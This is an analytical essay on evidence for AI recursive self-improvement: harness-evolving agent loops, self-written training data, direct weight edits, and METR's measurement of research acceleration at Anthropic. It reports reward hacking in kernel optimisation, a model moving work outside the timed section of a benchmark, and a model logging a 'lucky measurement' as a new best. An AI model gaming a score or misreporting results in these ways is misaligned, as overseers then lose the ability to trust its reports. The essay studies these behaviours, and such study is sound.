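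In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites the best version so far. The new version attempts all T tasks, and its grade is the mean of its private scores:

g(a) = [ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ] / T

Here r(t) is the private score of the solution that agent a submits on task t. If the grade is the highest yet, the outer agent edits this version next. The fixed budget prevents a version from getting a higher grade by using more resources, and the private data prevent it from tuning its solutions to the grade. The tasks cover machine learning, heuristic algorithms for combinatorial problems, and the improvement of other agents' harnesses.

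The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years engineering. It used Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash. Neither the outer agent nor the two models changed, and the improved versions never edited anything in the outer loop. Recursion requires the improved version to make the next improvement, so the main run was not recursive in that sense, despite the paper's title.

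Over eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-engineered agent on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four proposals.

Seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem. If every version were equally good and the grades differed only by chance, the tenth grade would have a one-in-ten chance of being the highest so far, the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance, and so on. As *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates, 99 useless proposals would produce about 4.2 acceptances on average. The final grade also benefits from selection by luck, because the outer loop chose versions by their private scores. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run (± gives one standard error):

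| | Starting agent | Best agent at step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests, performance score | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench: machine learning contests, percentile as a fraction | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench: machine learning research, % improvement | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
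| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecasting skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tasks. Its lead over the human-engineered agent was clear on ALE-Bench but negligible on FML-Bench. On the weather task, both evolved agents found the same kind of fix in all three attempts, while the other two agents found something comparable in at most one. Most of the progress came by step 47, after which only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose.

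The final agent differed from the starting agent in two main ways. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", favouring those that had done well but still using the others. Every five steps, it also tried to improve its best solution using a different strategy.

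The other change was to its memory. The starting agent put the full history of earlier attempts into its prompts, so they grew longer and more expensive. The final agent uses a short summary and adds a list of recurring errors only when at least 15% of its attempts have bugs. This made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same budget allowed more attempts where cost was the limit.

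Some of the other additions had little or no effect on research ability. A rule meant to avoid picking solutions with lucky scores never changed which solution the agent picked in the held-out runs. Another addition repaired a scoring script that wrongly marked a solution as failing every test case if it crashed on one. That repair may have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher, but it cannot explain the results on the four outside benchmarks.

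The final agent also did less reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Srikanth's team asked agents to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, and then put the kernels into the training code of real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speed-up there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%. With only 38 cases, the gap between 39% and 32% is three cases and could easily be chance, but the fall from 55% is more substantial. The count also includes kernels that failed in training for reasons other than reward hacking, so a lower rate may partly reflect more robust engineering.

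### The ignition test

Srikanth's team then took the best agent from the first 50 steps, accepted at step 47, and had it drive the outer loop in three new runs of 50 steps each. The human-engineered agent drove another three. All six runs started with the step-47 agent as the version to improve, so only the driver differed. They call this the ignition test, because they expect returns to accelerate only if the improved agent drives the loop better than the agent that produced it.

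Runs with the improved driver ended at an average grade of 0.780, and runs with the human-engineered driver ended at 0.782. Runs with the improved driver came close to their final average after about 20 steps, and those with the human-engineered driver took about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because grades are noisy and three runs per driver are too few to average out the differences between runs.

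A rough calculation shows how many runs would be enough. Suppose that the final grades of repeated runs have a standard deviation σ of 0.01. With three runs per driver, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

0.01 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.008

which is four times the observed gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

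n = 16 × σ² / d²

runs per driver. That is 16 runs for a difference of 0.01. But the whole main run gained only 0.075, or about 0.038 per 50 steps, so a driver that was 10% better would lead by only about 0.004. Detecting that would take 100 runs per driver. At the main run's pace each would last about four days, making 800 days in all if they ran one after another. Srikanth's team also wants to test each run's final agent on outside benchmarks, which would add to the cost.

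Under the same assumption, three runs would be enough to detect a very large difference: a driver that was twice as productive should have led by about 0.038, more than four standard errors. The result is therefore some evidence against a large improver gain, unless both drivers had reached a ceiling. They may have, because the second half of the main run, which used the same starting agent and the human-engineered driver, ended at a similar grade, 0.778. If Gemini 3 Flash cannot do much better than 0.78 on these tasks in any harness, final grades cannot distinguish a good driver from an excellent one. Speed still could, and the improved driver appeared faster. A more informative test would start from a weaker agent with more room to improve and count the steps to a fixed grade.

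Even a decisive tie would not refute premise 3, because the loop that produced the step-47 agent began with a much simpler agent, not the human-engineered one. If that starting agent would have driven runs poorly, then by matching the human-engineered agent, the loop has produced a better improver. Testing this would require the starting agent to drive some runs too.

### Swap tests in other systems

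Such comparisons are rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Twenty-six claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four, and in the fourth, STOP, the result depended on the model. One of the three studies with a positive result relied on AI judges for its main results, and its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

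*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer positive result. Its system can change its training data, its harness and its model's weights, and can rewrite the policies it uses to propose those changes. The same model plays every role, so no stronger model supplies the ideas. The original and rewritten improvers were given identical copies of one system and equal budgets. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2, almost 50% more, on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

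*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that the budget should include the resources used to find and test a new improver. If finding a better improver takes as many resources as ten rounds of ordinary improvement, it has to be used for many rounds before it has saved as many resources as the search used.

One successful swap is also not evidence that the next will succeed. For gains to compound, each new improver must beat the previous one, and the advantage must keep growing. Two studies in the audit compared several generations of improver from the same starting point and found that later ones did better, but neither stated that the budgets were equal.

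## Changing the model itself: weights, data and training code

A better harness gets more out of a model but leaves the model's own ability where it was. Suppose a model solves a certain task on 20% of its attempts, and a test can recognise a correct solution. A harness that allows five attempts raises the chance of success to

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the model can never solve the task, more attempts won't help. A harness can sometimes get around this by splitting the task into steps the model can manage, so the model's ability isn't an exact limit. But a loop that edits only the harness will probably reach a limit set by the model eventually, as AIDE² may have done with Gemini 3 Flash.

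A model can change its weights by writing the data it trains on, writing the training code, or editing the weights directly.

### Writing the training data

An early example is SEAL, a system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In its main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights had to learn short passages well enough to answer questions without looking at them. Each round of SEAL had four steps:

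1. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of statements that follow from it.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains briefly on the passage and the statements. This is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the list that produced the best copy, which makes it more likely to write lists of that kind.

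The table gives the share of questions answered correctly on new passages.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements by the model before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and statements by the model after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

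Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. The model's own restatements of the passage helped, and two rounds of SEAL made them at least as useful as those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds added little, apparently because the model had settled into writing short, separate facts.

SEAL discards the copies after testing them and keeps only the model's improved skill at writing training material. This improver gain was narrow and soon levelled off. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose settings for its own fine-tuning. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5% (from 8 to 29 out of 40). The experimenters had picked these puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings.

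A model that keeps each change to its weights can lose what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on a series of passages, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because old and new knowledge share the same weights, so adjusting them for one passage disturbs what the model learned from another. In a long loop, round 50 could undo the gains of round 5, and no one would notice unless the loop kept retesting everything.

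SEAL's tests are also slow. Training and testing one copy takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 trials, with five lists for each of 50 passages, takes two to three hours if the trials run one after another. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which most text doesn't have.

### Writing the training code

Anthropic has repeatedly tested how well its models can improve training code. According to the system card (the report released with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task is to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without graphics chips. The faster program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4× speed-up.

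The models in between also improved steadily. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports 69.6 times for the later Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic did not run its automated research tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

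Speeding up a small model's training is close to the easiest job in AI research to automate by trial and error. Someone else has already chosen the goal, the score is the running time, and checks reject code that no longer works. Each trial is quick because the model is small. Speed-ups also multiply, so three separate changes that each double the speed make the program eight times faster. Similar conditions help AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code.

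The starting program also leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training. Experts have usually removed the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains a company's main models. A faster program only produces the same small model sooner. To make the model better, someone has to choose a change to its design or data and then test whether it still helps at full size. That test may take weeks and a great many chips.

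Even a program's measured running time can be misleading. In some trials, Mythos Preview moved the work out of the timed part of the program, leaving only a lookup inside it. Anthropic excluded those trials from the score. Selection by luck can also occur with only one candidate, if it is measured repeatedly. In a separate optimisation job, the same model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly with identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as a new best, which its notes described as "same code, lucky measurement".

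### Editing the weights directly

In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked such algorithms and instead had models write programs that changed the weights. They used four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

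A session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 mathematics problems. The model can run code up to 200 times to read its weights or write new values. It can also run the network up to 20 times to answer practice problems or record hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It may not make certain edits, such as changing the part that turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, or multiplying a whole matrix by one number. The model runs on its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit cannot harm the reasoning it needs to correct that edit.

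To judge an edit, the model uses a paired test, in which the edited and unedited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem i out of m,

d(i) = share of answers correct with the edit − share correct without it

The estimated gain is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √m. Pairing cancels much of the random variation.

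The largest gains came from eight sessions with the 27-billion-weight model that included one more safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, the system tested it on 256 reserved problems and reported the result, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw. It withdrew in five of the eight sessions. In three of those it had found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. Fan's team tested the three submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each:

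| | Edit | Accuracy | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 57.2% | – |
| Session 1 | Raised one kind of setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 57.8% | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| Session 2 | Subtracted one direction, several times over, from the output of the last layer | 61.3% | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| Session 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1, by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

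The direction in session 2 was the average difference between the hidden states in answers that finished and those in answers that ran out of space. According to the model's explanation, the change in session 8 makes the layers' memory of earlier text fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The 6.6-point figure is the best of three, but its standard error is only about 0.8 points, so by Hu and Tang's formula, luck inflated it by at most about 0.7 points.

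The eight sessions all started from the base weights and differed only in their random seeds, so none built on another. Fan and colleagues describe the model in use as only getting better over the sessions, because each submitted edit replaced the previous one and happened to be better. Three independent results will come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The edited model never made any edits itself, so this is self-modification but not yet recursive self-improvement.

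Nearly all of the gain seems to come from answers that finish. An answer could be at most 16,384 tokens long, and one still in progress at that point counted as wrong. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Dividing accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives

- before the edit: 57.2 / 66.4 ≈ 86%
- after the edit: 63.8 / 73.9 ≈ 86%

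The edit from session 2 also gives 86%. The edited models finished more often, but their finished answers were no more likely to be right. Only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers were stuck in repetition, so most of those that hit the limit were just long. A higher limit would probably have let some of them finish without any edit.

The gain is still useful because shorter answers use less computing power. Large models also do better than small ones on this kind of test mostly because they finish more answers in time. On the practice problems, models of all four sizes got 95% to 97% of their finished answers right, but the smallest finished 13% of its answers and the largest 65%.

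### Repairing a copy, and the smaller models

Fan's team also gave each model a damaged copy of itself to repair. In the largest model's copy, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of its weights, and the copy could then solve none of the test problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model did the reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether a damaged model could repair itself.

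The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others it checked. It then reduced every extreme weight to 15 times the median, both in that matrix and in 19 undamaged ones. Accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Repairing only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so changing the other 19 lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The same repair also raised average accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

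This fault was easy to see with the right statistic. Noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread hardly affected the model, so damage strong enough to break it was also strong enough to stand out. But the smaller models all failed to repair their copies. The 9-billion-weight model printed a figure for the damaged matrix about eight times as large as for any other, but did not flag it.

They did no better on their own weights:

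- With 2 billion weights, nine in ten of the model's code runs failed. It described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edit.
- With 4 billion, the model ran 17 paired tests, and its edited version solved nothing in any of them. It kept adding edits until it had changed 240 parts of the network, then withdrew them all.
- With 9 billion, the model mostly added random noise. It tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, which could not reveal any harm, and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

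Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This fits the results for STOP, where GPT-4 could improve an improver and two weaker models could not. The evidence is thin, though, because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The largest model's only complete session at the same answer length also ended in a withdrawal. That model succeeded when shorter answers let it run 15 tests instead of 5. The models differed less in the edits they thought of than in whether they acted on their test results.

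### Letting the edited model make the next edit

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a model edit its own weights and then had the edited model write the next round of edits, a step Fan's team had not taken. They used a newer 27-billion-weight model, Qwen3.8. In each generation, the current model answers 500 fresh mathematics problems and studies its own reasoning. It then writes eight programs in separate sessions, each of which builds an edit. The system scores all eight edits on a hidden set of 500 problems, called the gate, and merges the best one into the weights if it beats the current model by any margin.

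The model gained 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 points on the gate in the first four generations and nothing in the fifth, for a total of 2.5 points. On a separate set of 500 problems not used in the loop, accuracy rose by only 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%.

Selection by luck would produce the gap between the 2.5-point gain on the gate and the 1.45-point held-out gain. The loop always picked the best of eight edits on the same gate and accepted any lead, however small. A gain of 0.1 points is two answers out of 2,000. Judging by the intervals in Fan's similar test, the standard error of each gain is probably between 0.7 and 1 point. The best of eight useless edits, all compared with the same baseline, would then appear to gain about that much on average, which could account for much of the first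 1.2 points. The held-out gain is only about one and a half to two standard errors above zero.

It is also unclear whether the edited models were better editors. Zhang and Li argue that the editor improves together with the model it edits, but they did not run the loop with the original model writing every edit for comparison. Later editors could learn from the records of all earlier attempts. People also supplied some of the technique, because the prompt suggested finding the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones and removing it.

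### How these gains compare with a new model

New training runs have produced much larger gains than self-editing, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison. The self-edited models gained at most 6.6 points on one kind of mathematics problem. On SWE-bench, new models went from low single digits to nearly the maximum score in two years. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours, about 180 times as long.

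A comparison within the Qwen3.5 family is fairer. On a similar set of problems, the 9-billion-weight model scored 47.5% and the 27-billion-weight model scored 58.5%. The best self-edit therefore gained about 60% as much as tripling the model's size, at least on a test where scores depend heavily on finishing in time. The self-edit took a few hours on a single graphics chip, far less computation than training usually takes.

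Edits that take little compute could still matter if a model could combine hundreds of them. The direct edits so far are simple, such as raising one setting by the same amount in 48 layers or removing one direction from a few matrices. They can correct an unwanted behavior, but they seem to have little room to store new knowledge or skills. The next training run may remove the behavior anyway, because developers who see that a third of a model's answers hit the length limit can train its successor to be briefer.

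## Measured speed-up of research inside AI companies

People still direct the training runs that produce new models, but they now do much of the work with the help of existing ones. If this help brings the next model sooner, and the next model helps more, then an AI company is already running the software loop with people inside it. Four measures bear on whether this is happening, and people often mistake one for another:

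- the amount of code that staff and their AI tools write
- the time it takes to finish a given task
- the amount of useful research that comes out
- the pace at which the company's models improve

A large gain in one measure can shrink to a small gain in the next. Suppose an engineer spends half of each week writing code and the other half on reviews, plans and meetings. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, a week's work takes

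0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 weeks

so the engineer does about 1.8 times as much work. Even instant code would only double it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. Research also depends on experiments, which take just as long to run when the code for them arrives early. The argument for recursive self-improvement depends on the pace at which models improve, and that is the hardest of the four to measure.

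### Code written

Claude wrote 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

Code per engineer hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but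 nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work.

More code also means more to check, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Code that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in its *Notes* that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

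Thomas Kwa of METR argues that an eightfold increase in code nevertheless implies that AI makes individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, under standard economic assumptions. A simple model gives a feel for how such an argument works. Suppose output depends on code and on all other work as

output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. This assumes the new code is as useful as the old. If all the code together is only four times as useful as before, output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

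### Self-estimates and timed work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to how much they would have produced with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out the extra work that inflates measures of how much code people write. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research had shown that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

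*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial by METR, studied sixteen developers working on real tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts forecast a cut of 38% to 39%. According to a summary on the educational mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, the developers took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them faster.

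The trial is weak evidence about the speed of programmers in late 2026, because the tools it tested are long out of date. Its lasting result is the gap between how fast developers felt they were working and how fast they actually were. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that pointed towards a speed-up from AI, but the experiment had become difficult to run. Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and they tended to hold back the tasks where they expected it to help most, which would make the measured speed-up smaller than the real one.

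METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on unpublished material, including the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

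Employees who say AI makes them four times as productive could mean several things, even if they answer honestly and carefully. A researcher who makes four times as many charts may well report four times the output without reaching conclusions four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict interpretation, in which the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including the thinking and the meetings. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

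Anthropic's records of actual work suggest that agents have become much more useful, though the records don't measure time saved. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed over that period. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic thought this would normally have taken two to three days.

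### Better research decisions

An agent that writes code quickly can still waste time on the wrong experiment, so Anthropic tested Claude's judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction during a session with Claude. Several models read each session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

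Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so even a mediocre adviser would win fairly often. The 64% therefore does not mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The comparison between models is more useful, because all of them were tested on the same moments. A rise of 13 points in five months is probably more than chance, though the judge came from the same family as the models and may be biased towards their choices.

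Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents research how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so it is unclear how useful the result was for Anthropic's real work.

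If AI were greatly increasing research output, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compiled public records of discoveries and looked for changes in the trend. It found that the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, though mathematical results are harder to count. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, showed no dramatic acceleration.

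The last result is the most relevant to the software loop, which depends on finding better algorithms. It is also a little surprising because a computer can usually check an optimisation as easily as a security flaw. One explanation is that METR counted only public discoveries, and an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train a model has a strong reason to keep it private.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

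Outsiders need to see a company's internal data to measure the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

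The main public evidence is AECI, an Anthropic index that combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. It follows a similar index by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied its method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

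A doubling could also reflect a single jump rather than a faster trend. One unusually good model raises the average pace for the year, even if progress before and after it is no faster than it used to be. A self-improvement loop should keep the pace high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of released models could still fit a one-off jump with Mythos Preview, but that the internal models METR added rule it out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

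The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". On this account, AI would be responsible for at most the steeper trend after the jump.

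Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without any self-improvement loop. The recent rise is also more impressive because METR's comparison period began at about the time of this earlier acceleration.

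### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that most of the acceleration at the time, perhaps 80%, was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The 80% therefore refers mostly to people working faster with AI rather than AI working alone.

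Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't see the analysis behind that conclusion either.

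Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Moving chips from safety to capabilities could speed up capabilities progress without any help from AI. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

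The conflicts of interest could bias the result in either direction. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. A company might want to appear fast before selling shares, or slower when it faces new safety obligations. METR is funded by donations and reached a higher figure than Anthropic had published.

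A more basic problem is that benchmark scores may not reflect ability at real work. Scores on many of the benchmarks are now close to the maximum, which makes further progress hard to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. If the gap had stayed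 constant, both would have grown at the same rate, and it would not affect a measure of acceleration. The data come from other companies' models, but they give some reason to think that a doubled pace on benchmarks means less than a doubled pace on real research.

### What a doubled pace would imply about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate their speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

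Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose that each used to account for half of the growth. If the growth from compute stays the same, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double:

0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

If algorithms used to account for two-thirds, then 2.5 times is enough. The next step concerns the people who look for better algorithms, since they need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

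pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. Running this model forwards, with algorithms and training compute each accounting for half of the earlier growth, gives the following:

| Speed-up of research labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|
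| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra puts the necessary labour speed-up at four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, arguing that faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff have informally estimated that the newest internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

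Under this model, the published figures could be consistent. Even if the median answer of "four times" in March was right, the overall pace would have risen by only about half. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 in late September.

A sceptic can use the same calculation against METR's result. In the spring, the Redwood Research essay found a fourfold gain in researchers' speed implausible. Someone who similarly doubts that researchers are now working nine times as fast should conclude that AI has not doubled the pace of research. Either the pace has risen by less, or something else has contributed a good deal. The square root is also an assumption. If experiments limit research more than it implies, the necessary labour speed-up would be even larger and harder to believe.

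### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic has committed itself in advance to a definition of when AI is greatly speeding up its research. The definition is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra describes it, two conditions must hold:

1. The company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
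2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other resources.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

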